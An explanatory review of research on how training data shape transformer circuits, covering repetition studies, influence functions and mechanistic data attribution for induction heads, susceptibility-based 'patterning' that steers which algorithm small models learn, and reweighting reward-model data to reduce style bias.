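In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers with 35 million parameters on 600 million examples of multiplication modulo 67, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Models that saw a new problem every time averaged 3% accuracy, which is chance. Models trained on 50 million distinct problems, each seen about 12 times, averaged 59.5%. With 10 million or fewer distinct problems, the models overfitted and failed.

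Repeating a random subset more often than the rest also helped. On finding greatest common divisors, models that drew a quarter of their examples from a fixed set of 50,000 mastered 69 of the 100 divisors in the test, compared with 27 for models that treated all examples alike. But this worked only when each batch mixed repeated and other examples. Models failed when each batch came from only one set, which casts some doubt on a schedule that begins with the subset alone. Charton and Kempe repeated problems exactly, whereas the biographies describe the same people in new words, so the model has to learn the fact and not just the example.

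Zucchet and colleagues cite *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) as a case where low diversity shortens the plateau but harms generalisation. In that paper, transformers continued sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A model can memorise the training chains and identify which one produced the prompt, or it can estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt. With few chains, models did well on those chains and poorly on new ones. Above about 64 chains, the gap nearly disappeared for a time, though with longer training some models went back to relying on memorised chains. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it estimated the probabilities from the prompt. The risk to generalisation is smaller when a model is learning to recall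 facts about known people, because memorisation is then the goal.

*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite effect, with diversity shortening the plateau. A transformer received example inputs and outputs of an unknown function and had to predict the output for a new input. It left the plateau after 35,600 steps when trained on linear functions alone, but after only 1,900 when trained on six kinds of function together, even though just a sixth of each batch was linear. The model failed to learn one parity task in a million steps when trained on it alone, but left the plateau on that task after 2,300 steps in the mixture.

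Here each prompt contains a new function, so the model cannot succeed by storing the answers. During the plateau, it identifies the kind of function and gives the best answer possible without using the examples, much as the biography model predicts that a city comes next but not which one. Kim and colleagues think that the tasks share some structure that is hard to learn, and that training on several forms of it makes it easier to learn. Consistent with this, a model saved as it left the plateau on one task learned others sooner. Training first on a retrieval task that induction heads solve did not help significantly, so the shared structure remains unidentified. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a task based on random automata that shortened the plateaus of other tasks without having its own shortened.

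These results are compatible if the useful data are those that train the mechanism the model still lacks. Adding people to the dataset gives the model more facts to store but no new use for the retrieval circuit, while adding tasks can give it more ways to learn a common procedure. A recommendation to reduce diversity should therefore specify what the model should see less of, and until when.

### A rival explanation for the speed-up

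Starting with a subset may also help for reasons unrelated to a reusable circuit. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) used artificial tasks such as parity and modular addition to study schedules that begin with a small dataset and expand it. They attribute much of the speed-up to accidental regularities in the small sample, which make some layers grow faster than others and leave the network better placed to learn. An initial phase with random labels sped up later learning about as much as one with real labels. Adjusting the initial sizes or learning rates of individual layers reduced, and sometimes removed, the advantage of small datasets.

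In transformers, the adjustments that mattered included those to the query and key weights, which determine attention. This is consistent with attention being the bottleneck in the biographies, but it suggests that changing an optimiser setting might work as well as changing the data. A good control would tune the learning rate of the attention weights separately and see whether the warm-up still helps. This would be better than repeating the random-label test on biographies, which would not settle the question because the facts there are already arbitrary.

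### Repetition in natural text

Later studies on natural text test repetition, but not training on a small subset before the full corpus. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest controlled pretraining study, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens and were scattered throughout training. The researchers varied how many times each of these documents appeared.

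Repetition raised the loss on new text by 1.0% to 4.2% at the most harmful setting for each model and training length. For the largest model trained for the standard length, that setting was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and the model ended with the loss it would have reached without repetition using 67% of the compute. Many repeats of a tiny pool, or a few repeats of a large one, usually did less harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues note that an earlier study linked such damage to weaker induction heads, the reverse of what happened in the small key-value task.

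This is evidence against repeating natural documents throughout training, but weaker evidence about a short warm-up. The documents were repeated word for word for the whole run, and the outcome measured was general loss, not when a particular circuit formed. Timing probably matters, since *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models tolerated the most repetition under a constant learning rate and less when the rate began to fall earlier. The paper suggests that models fit repeated text more closely when the learning rate is low. If so, repeating data only at the start of a run might do less damage.

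Results on repeating data in later stages of training are mixed. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, more passes over a smaller set of worked solutions beat fewer passes over a larger set, but it does not explain why. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a LLaMA model with one billion parameters was trained repeatedly on documents about particular entities. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though its loss on the documents did not rise.

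The gain may also be smaller on ordinary corpora. Liu and colleagues do not expect to see the small-dataset advantage directly in many of them, partly because web text already contains many near-duplicates and partly because it lacks the clear structure of their tasks. Charton and Kempe likewise believe that quotations, copied passages and duplicated code already provide some of the benefit during pretraining. They think repetition is better tried in fine-tuning, where the data are more carefully selected and repeat less.

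## Tracing a circuit back to the training text that builds it

Zucchet and colleagues used the structure of a circuit to work out which fictional people a model should train on first. Ordinary pretraining text is too varied for this reasoning, so researchers need to calculate which texts strengthen a given component. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan did this for individual attention heads, then retrained the models with the influential text duplicated or masked. Induction heads formed earlier with duplication and later with masking, but the altered runs reached similar head scores in the end.

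### Influence functions

The direct way to measure how a training sample affects a model is to retrain the model without it, but this takes a separate run for every sample. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from a single trained model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

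Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and suppose that training has found the weights that minimise it. Now give one sample $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ instead, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that sample. The minimum moves by some amount $\Delta\theta$. The gradient of a quantity, written $\nabla$, lists how fast it changes with each weight, and at a minimum the gradient is zero. For small $\epsilon$, this condition becomes

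$$H\,\Delta\theta+\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta=-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. It describes the curvature of the training loss, or how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in each direction. If $f$ is any smooth measurement of the model, its rate of change with $\epsilon$ is the influence of $z$ on $f$:

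$$\mathcal{I}(z,f)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z).$$

Papers use different sign conventions for the score. Here, as in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a positive score predicts that giving the sample slightly more weight would raise $f$.

As an illustration, take an imaginary attention head with only two weights. Its score $f$ rises equally with both, so $\nabla f=(1,1)$. The training loss curves steeply along the first weight and gently along the second:

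$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three texts then have these influences on the head:

| Text | Gradient of its loss | Influence if curvature is ignored | Influence with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| C | (−2, 1) | 1 | −1.5 |

Text A has the larger gradient, but it acts on a parameter that the other data strongly constrain. Text B's gradient is half as large, but it acts on a second parameter that moves easily. Giving B an extra weight of 0.01 would shift the second parameter by 0.02 and raise the head's score by about 0.02. Accounting for curvature changes the sign of text C's estimated effect, from helping the head to hindering it.

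A real Hessian is far too large to invert directly. In the smallest Pythia model, the query and key matrices of one head together have 8,192 weights, so their Hessian alone has about 67 million entries. A method called K-FAC approximates it with two much smaller matrices, $A$ for the covariance of the layer's inputs and $S$ for the covariance of the gradients at its outputs:

$$H\approx A\otimes S, \qquad (A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}.$$

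The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For this head, $A$ is 128 by 128 and $S$ is 64 by 64, so both are easy to invert. Chen, Luo and Pan used EK-FAC, a refinement that keeps K-FAC's directions but re-estimates the curvature along each of them.

### How far to trust the scores

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, and a model whose heads are still forming is far from a minimum. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) adds that classical influence functions ignore the order of the data. Grosse and colleagues expected their own method to miss the formation of complex circuits, which Chen, Luo and Pan wanted to explain.

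In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores find the right text. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. For cases that only the full model had learned, they checked whether the highest-scoring sentences were the ones they had removed. K-FAC was the most consistent of three approximations. For quantifiers after "there", as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", although a simple keyword search found the pronouns every time.

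Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". So influence scores seem more reliable for describing a group of texts than for judging a single one, and only retraining can show whether the group has the predicted effect.

### Aiming at one attention head

Most studies use the loss on a test example as $f$. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced it with a score for one component and calculated all gradients only for that component's weights:

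$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{MDA}}(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top}\,\hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}f_h.$$

Here $\theta_h$ are the weights of head $h$, $\hat H_{\theta_h}$ is the approximate Hessian for those weights, and $f_h$ is the head's score. A sample ranks high if training on it would change these weights so that the head performs its function better.

For a previous-token head, $f_h$ is the average attention it pays to the preceding position in random text, and $\theta_h$ is its query and key weights. For an induction head, $f_h$ has to cover copying as well as attention. The researchers fed the model random sequences with repeats and defined $f_h$ as how much the head's own output raises the logits of the tokens that correctly continue the repeats. A token's logit is the number that the model converts into its probability.

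The relevant weights are then the head's query, key, value and output matrices. Chen, Luo and Pan treated the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on their product, and added the influence through the value and output matrices separately. When they tried a score based on attention alone, it selected less effective text.

### Duplicating and masking the influential text

The researchers trained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and scored every training sample from the period when the chosen head formed. For the smallest model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which covered 1,024,000 samples of 2,048 tokens each.

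In one set of runs, they inserted extra copies of the highest-scoring samples, at step 900 for the smallest model. In another, they masked those samples to exclude them from the weight updates. They say both changes affected at most 10% of the samples, although their duplication settings for the largest model come to 12%. In control runs, they duplicated or masked the same number of randomly chosen samples.

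In all four models, duplicating the influential samples made induction heads form sooner than duplicating random ones did. Masking the influential samples delayed or suppressed the heads, while masking random samples made hardly any difference. Previous-token heads responded the same way.

The random control doesn't rule out the possibility that any repetitive text would have the same effect. Chen, Luo and Pan therefore built a stricter control with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the influential samples, matched for entropy and subject area. This control had a weaker effect than the influential samples, so the scores captured more than repetition.

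They also checked that the change in head score reflected a change in what the head does. In the 14-million-parameter model, they disabled the head and measured how far the logit of the correct continuation fell. The size of the drop ranked the runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

### What the influential text looks like

The highest-ranked samples contain a lot of long-range repetition. One is an XML settings file that defines a series of colours in nearly identical blocks of encoded characters. Others include a LaTeX discussion of topology that repeats the same symbols, a database export with long duplicated records, and a string of four letters repeated many times. A developer might well discard some of this text as junk, even though its repetition helps train induction heads.

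Influence is heavy-tailed, meaning a small share of the samples accounts for much of the total. Among samples with positive scores for the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the influence. Grosse and colleagues also found a heavy tail for ordinary model outputs, though the influence was spread over many texts.

Different induction heads in the model had largely the same influential samples, but other heads did not. When Chen, Luo and Pan took the 100,000 best samples for one induction head and scored them for every head, most heads of other kinds scored about a tenth as high as the induction heads. Changing the data for one induction head also changed the others, so the method identifies text that supports the mechanism in general and cannot be used to adjust one head alone.

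### The data changed the speed of formation

Runs with duplicated or masked samples eventually reached similar induction head scores. The heads formed even without the masked tenth, which by the method's estimate supplied up to half of the positive influence. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads arise from the training text as a whole, and that influential samples mainly change how quickly they form.

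In a more extreme test on the smallest model, they masked a random 95% of the samples during part of the formation period, which left an average of about 51 samples in each batch of 1,024. The head score still rose noticeably.

This shows that a model can build an induction head from far less text than it normally receives. Repetitive text may still be necessary, because a random 5% of the corpus contains about the same proportion of XML and LaTeX as the whole.

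Aoyama and colleagues found that sufficiently unrepetitive text can prevent induction heads altogether. They trained 60 small models on artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of real text and varied two properties. Frequency was the proportion of positions at which a token from an earlier pair A B recurs. Reliability was the probability that B follows again. When reliability was 0.1, no induction heads formed at any frequency they tried. When frequency was 0.1, heads formed unless reliability was 0.2 or lower. Their fitted boundary between success and failure is

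$$P_{\text{reliability}}=0.156\,P_{\text{frequency}}^{-0.378}.$$

The conclusion that data affect only how fast a circuit forms therefore applies to corpora well above this boundary, as the Pythia corpus evidently is.

Faster formation is useful only if it improves the finished model, and there is little sign that it does. In three Pythia models, Chen, Luo and Pan found that duplicating influential text left loss on Wikipedia articles and recall of facts almost unchanged. Aoyama and colleagues, who changed the timing by varying batch and context size, found that earlier formation was associated with a lower final loss only up to a point.

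### Whether timing matters

Induction heads form abruptly, but the influential samples were spread evenly over the training period. To test whether a sample's original position mattered, Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in the run. Samples from every period worked better than random ones. The researchers infer that progress accumulates steadily until the head suddenly becomes effective, and that influential text makes this happen sooner.

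Whereas that experiment changed where the samples came from, Lee and colleagues changed when the model trained on them. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that continue a repeated pair during a single 500-step window. In the unaltered run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight during the first 500 steps, or between steps 1,000 and 1,500, delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference. In windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it made the heads form earlier, in some cases at about step 5,000.

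Lee and colleagues could relate these effects to a different influence measure, which does not require the model to be at a minimum:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i,z_j)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta),\,\mathcal{L}(z_j,\theta)\big).$$

The covariance is taken over many slightly altered versions of the model. If the losses on two repeated patterns tend to fall together, learning one helps with the other, and the value is negative. Extra weight on repeated tokens helped when this value was falling quickly in the unaltered run. The result comes from a very small model, with one run for each window, but it suggests that a developer designing a curriculum would need to know both which texts are influential and when the model can benefit from them.

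The kind of text that matters most may also change over a full training run. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) scored samples from 18 Pythia runs by how much each sample moved the weights towards their final values. Literature was relatively more influential early in training, and science and technology later. They did not test this by retraining models with the data in a different order, and their scores depend on the final weights of the original run.

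### The link to in-context learning

Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning in the altered runs, using the loss on Wikipedia text:

$$\text{ICL score}=\mathcal{L}_{500}-\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the average loss at the $i$-th token. A more negative score means that the model predicts better once it has more context. Unlike the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, this one averages over all of the first 50 tokens. These include the opening words, which are especially hard to predict, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

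Duplicating influential text improved both this score and the induction heads, and masking it worsened both. This experiment usefully adds to the earlier evidence because it changes the heads through natural training data. But the same text could also improve the use of context in other ways, and Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. The score also doesn't directly measure few-shot performance, the ability to do a task from a handful of examples, which stronger induction heads may or may not improve.

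### Generating similar text automatically

Scoring a corpus takes a lot of computation, so Chen, Luo and Pan tried to produce the useful patterns directly. They had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describe the structure of the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model as templates, which gave about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each pattern to generate new text with that structure. The researchers inserted 100,000 of these synthetic samples into the training of the smallest model, 20,000 into each of the next two, and 10,000 into the largest.

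| Model trained | Source of the patterns | Baseline head score | Score with synthetic text | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

The scores come from the end of the period in which the heads form, so they reflect faster development but do not establish that the finished heads are stronger. The table also lacks a comparison with an equal amount of random text. For the smallest model, the synthetic samples would fill about 98 batches, and if they were added on top of the normal data, extra training could explain some of the gain.

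Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns did. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as evidence that the same structures build induction heads at every size, so developers could use a small model to find data for a large one. That would save a great deal of computation, but this is only one comparison. A language model also summarised both sets of patterns, and it may have summarised one better than the other.

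A follow-up on the smallest model compared synthetic text with the natural samples it was based on. Synthetic text worked better in amounts of up to 50,000 samples, and natural text worked better at 100,000, perhaps because the templates had run out of variety. Natural samples helped more when they were spread over 500 steps than when they were added all at once, but for synthetic text this held only for the smaller amounts.

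### Larger models and indirect effects

The retraining experiments stop at 160 million parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan calculated influence scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours, but they only inspected the top-ranked text. That text included tables of monthly figures, lists of similar search queries and runs of related words, so it often repeated a format rather than exact tokens. It is unknown whether adding or removing such text would change the larger models.

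Restricting the calculation to one head also leaves out indirect effects. For instance, text that strengthens a previous-token head should also help the induction head that relies on it. The formula misses this effect because it holds the rest of the model fixed. Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up influence along the whole path but decided this would make it too hard to separate the effects on the two heads.

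Other heads can also compensate, as they did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. In the 14-million-parameter model, the interventions mostly moved the heads' scores in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger.

Finally, the method needs a component with a known function. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) avoid this requirement for refusal by targeting a simple formula that predicts refusal from internal features. Other researchers have computed influence scores for character traits. Susceptibilities measure how internal structure responds to small shifts in the data, and researchers can use them in reverse to calculate which data should produce a desired change in structure.

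## Calculating which data would produce a wanted circuit

Chen, Luo and Pan asked which texts build a given attention head. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead specify a change in several internal measurements at once, then solve an equation for the change in the data that should produce it. They call this patterning and present it as the reverse of interpretability. In a small language model, they used it to speed up the formation of induction heads or almost prevent it. In a bracket-matching task, it changed which of two algorithms the models learned, though in one of the two cases the reason was not the one they had predicted.

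### The posterior and the local learning coefficient

The method looks at a trained model together with its neighbours, meaning other settings of the weights that predict almost as well. The Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over such settings, in which a lower loss means a higher probability:

$$p(w)\propto e^{-n\beta L(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average loss with weights $w$, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability falls as the loss rises. The prior $\varphi(w)$ can favour weights close to the trained model. To sample from the posterior, researchers start at the trained weights and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a pull towards the starting point keeps the weights nearby. This produces many slightly different models.

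The shape of the cloud depends on how the model does its task. It is wide in directions where a weight hardly matters or where other weights can compensate, and narrow where the algorithm needs exact values. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how constrained the solution is. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. Then

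$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss rises as $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area and $\lambda=1$. If the second weight has no effect, the loss rises only as $w_1^2$ and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ then leaves 71% of the area, so $\lambda=0.5$ and this solution has more slack than the first.

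If two solutions, A and B, fit $n$ training examples equally well but A has the lower coefficient, A is more probable under the posterior by a factor of roughly $n^{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}$. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2 between the coefficients, that factor is about a million. Raising the coefficient of an unwanted solution should therefore make it less probable, even if it still fits the data perfectly.

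### Susceptibilities

New data changes the loss, and so changes the cloud. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities to measure this response. Take any measurement $\phi$ of the model and mix a small proportion $h$ of some probe text into the training data. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ over the cloud changes:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\right|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_{\text{probe}}-L\big],$$

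where $\ell_{\text{probe}}$ is the loss on the probe text. The second equality makes the method practical. A researcher can estimate the response from the way $\phi$ and the loss on the probe text vary together across the existing cloud, without retraining anything.

For an attention head, Wang and Murfet freeze all other weights and let $\phi$ be the rise in loss as the head's own weights vary. The average of $\phi$ is closely related to the head's local learning coefficient. Lee and colleagues' influence measure is a covariance of the same kind, but between the losses on two texts.

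*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates the idea with a 20-by-20 grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with a single gap divides the grid in half. At moderate temperatures, one magnet's covariance with its own half peaked at more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so random fluctuations alone revealed the wall. Near the temperature at which the whole grid aligns, the ratio between the two covariances fell towards 1.

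They also show that susceptibilities and influence functions agree to leading order, apart from a constant factor, if the loss curves upward in every direction around the trained weights. If some directions are flat, the inverse Hessian used in influence functions does not exist, but the covariance used in susceptibilities still does.

### Solving for the data

With several measurements and many texts, the susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$, with one row per measurement and one column per text. Leaving out constant factors, a small change $dh$ in the data changes the measurements by

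$$d\mu=\chi\,dh.$$

Patterning reverses this. For a wanted change $d\mu_{\text{target}}$, it uses

$$dh_{\text{opt}}=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. This gives the smallest data change that achieves the target or, if none does, the smallest one that comes as close as possible.

As an illustration, imagine two attention heads and two kinds of text that affect them almost identically:

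$$\chi=\begin{pmatrix}1.05&0.95\\0.95&1.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table compares the solutions for this matrix with those for a matrix in which all four entries are exactly 1.

| Wanted change in the two heads | Data change, nearly identical effects | Data change, identical effects |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | (10, −10) | (0, 0), which achieves nothing |
| (1, 0) | (5.25, −4.75) | (0.25, 0.25), which gives (0.5, 0.5) |

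Strengthening both heads is easy because each text strengthens both. Strengthening one head and weakening the other takes a data change 20 times as large, because it relies on the small difference between the texts' effects. If the texts have the same effects, no mixture of them can do this.

Measurement error makes this worse. If the true entries were all 1 and noise produced the values 1.05 and 0.95, the formula would give a very large data change based on a difference that does not exist. Elliott and Murfet recommend damping weak directions by replacing the factor $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of a direction, with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+r)$ for some small $r$. In the example, the strengths are 2 and 0.1. Setting $r=0.1$ shrinks the change of (10, −10) to about (0.9, −0.9) and barely affects (0.5, 0.5).

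### Strengthening and suppressing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They measured each head's susceptibility to individual tokens in context and split the resulting matrix into independent patterns, much as the example splits into moving the heads together or apart. The second-largest pattern accounted for only 2.2% of the variation, but it linked the induction circuit to repeated text. In an abstract about an enzyme, for instance, it picked out rare biological terms from their second appearance onward.

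When the target lies along a single pattern, the equation reduces to giving more or less weight to the matching tokens. The researchers multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 on the tokens most strongly linked to the induction circuit, by 1 on unrelated tokens, and by intermediate values on the rest. They chose these values because the theory supplied only the direction. For each setting, they trained four models from different random seeds for about 20,000 steps.

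With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores than in ordinary training. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way.

Suppressing the circuit had the side effect of altering the heads' susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. When Wang and Murfet compared one model from each setting on the original text, the ordinary model had the lowest loss, so more and earlier induction heads did not produce a better language model. This is unsurprising, because only the ordinary model had trained on exactly that objective.

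The experiment shows that these tokens matter for the circuit, but it only weakly tests whether the calculation was needed to find them. Wang and Murfet report no control that reweighted an equal number of random tokens. Şahin and colleagues included such a control in their copying experiment and found the relevant tokens with a simple rule about repeated pairs. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model once. The method would be more useful when nobody can guess which text supports a mechanism.

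### Masking tokens and masking samples

Setting token weights to 0 nearly prevented induction heads from forming, whereas masking the most influential samples in the mechanistic data attribution experiments only delayed them. Masking removed up to a tenth of the samples, each a long stretch of text, and left all the repeated phrases in the rest. Wang and Murfet instead removed the training signal from strongly repetitive tokens wherever they occurred, so the model still received those tokens as context but gained almost nothing by learning to predict them.

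This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads need a minimum amount of repetition. Masking repeats throughout the corpus may push the effective training signal below that minimum, whereas removing some repetitive documents does not.

How long each intervention lasted may also explain part of the difference. Chen, Luo and Pan masked samples from the period in which the heads formed, so their models later trained on normal data. Wang and Murfet kept the token weights in place for the whole run, which ended at about 20,000 steps. They did not test whether the heads would appear if the weights were returned to normal.

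Sample-level changes are simpler to implement because they only require filtering or duplicating documents. Token-level changes are more precise but require a modified loss function and a score for every token.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment used strings of up to 40 brackets. The model had to decide whether each string was properly nested, as "(()())" is and "())(" is not. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was badly nested. The data was therefore fit perfectly both by an algorithm that checks the nesting and by one that only checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

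The omitted strings show which algorithm a model has learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them, which is correct, while a model that counts accepts them. Accuracy on these strings, which the researchers call out-of-distribution accuracy, is therefore close to 1 for nesting and close to 0 for counting. Models trained on identical data can learn either algorithm, depending on the random seed and the order of the data.

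Wang and Murfet wanted to raise the local learning coefficient of one solution relative to the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudoinverse gives each training string a weight proportional to

$$\chi^{\text{count}}-\chi^{\text{nest}},$$

the difference between its effects on the two coefficients. A string with a large positive value should make counting more constrained and so favour nesting. They estimated these values for 1,024 strings, using the three models with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy and the three with the lowest.

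Two recognisable types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings would be valid without two extra closing brackets at the end, and were predicted to constrain the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and for much of their length more brackets have closed than opened. These should constrain the counting solution. Both algorithms reject both types, so adding more of them gives the model no direct information about which rule is correct.

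The researchers wrote programs to generate more strings of each type and replaced negative examples in the training set with these strings, rather than applying the calculated weights. They then trained 100 models on each dataset, combining ten random seeds with ten data orders.

| Training data | Predicted effect on the coefficients | Measured effect | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
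| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

The first change worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The second also moved the models in the intended direction, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet expected. They had meant to make counting more constrained, but the new strings made nesting less constrained instead.

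This result makes sense from the strings alone. Many almost-equal strings contain an obvious nesting error, so a nesting algorithm can reject them easily, while a counting algorithm has to detect a small imbalance. Someone might have chosen them for that reason without measuring anything. The study does not include a comparison with strings chosen by hand, which would show how much the susceptibilities contributed.

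Wang and Murfet think the second effect was smaller because almost-equal strings were already more common than almost-nested ones. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 were almost-equal and about 500 were almost-nested.

### Where the theory may fail

The equation holds for very small changes in the data, and these changes were large. The first new bracket dataset replaced over a third of the negative examples, and the second removed about two thirds of the original ones. Multiplying the loss on a token by 0 or 4 is also a large change. Wang and Murfet suggest that the size of the changes may be why the almost-equal strings had an unexpected effect on the coefficients.

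The theory describes Bayesian sampling, but developers train models by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the correspondence between the two is a hypothesis and count their results as evidence for it. The original bracket models suggest that the correspondence is loose at best. With 200,000 training examples, even a difference of 1 between the coefficients would make one solution about 200,000 times more probable than the other. Unless the coefficients were nearly equal, almost every run should have learned the same algorithm, but the models were split between algorithms.

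Estimating the susceptibilities adds another source of error. In *Linear response estimators for singular statistical models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) proved that estimates based on a finite dataset approach the theoretical values as $n\beta$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks. The proof concerns exact averages over the posterior, but in practice researchers approximate them with a limited number of noisy training steps.

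### Patterning in larger models

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to reward models with up to 27 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train assistants. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Since the answer marked as better is often the longer one, many reward models learn to favour length and elaborate formatting.

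The researchers measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. On its Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. On its Hard comparisons, the incorrect one does, and on its Normal comparisons the styles match. They took the loss on each group as a measurement and set a target that raised the Easy loss and lowered the Hard loss. Each of the 74,508 training pairs then received the weight

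$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu_{\text{target}})_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the better and worse answers. A second version used 15 measurements, one for each combination of difficulty and five subject areas. For a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, was:

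| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 measurements | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 measurements | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. With three measurements, the model gained as much on Hard comparisons as it lost on Easy ones. It relied less on style but did not become better at judging answers overall.

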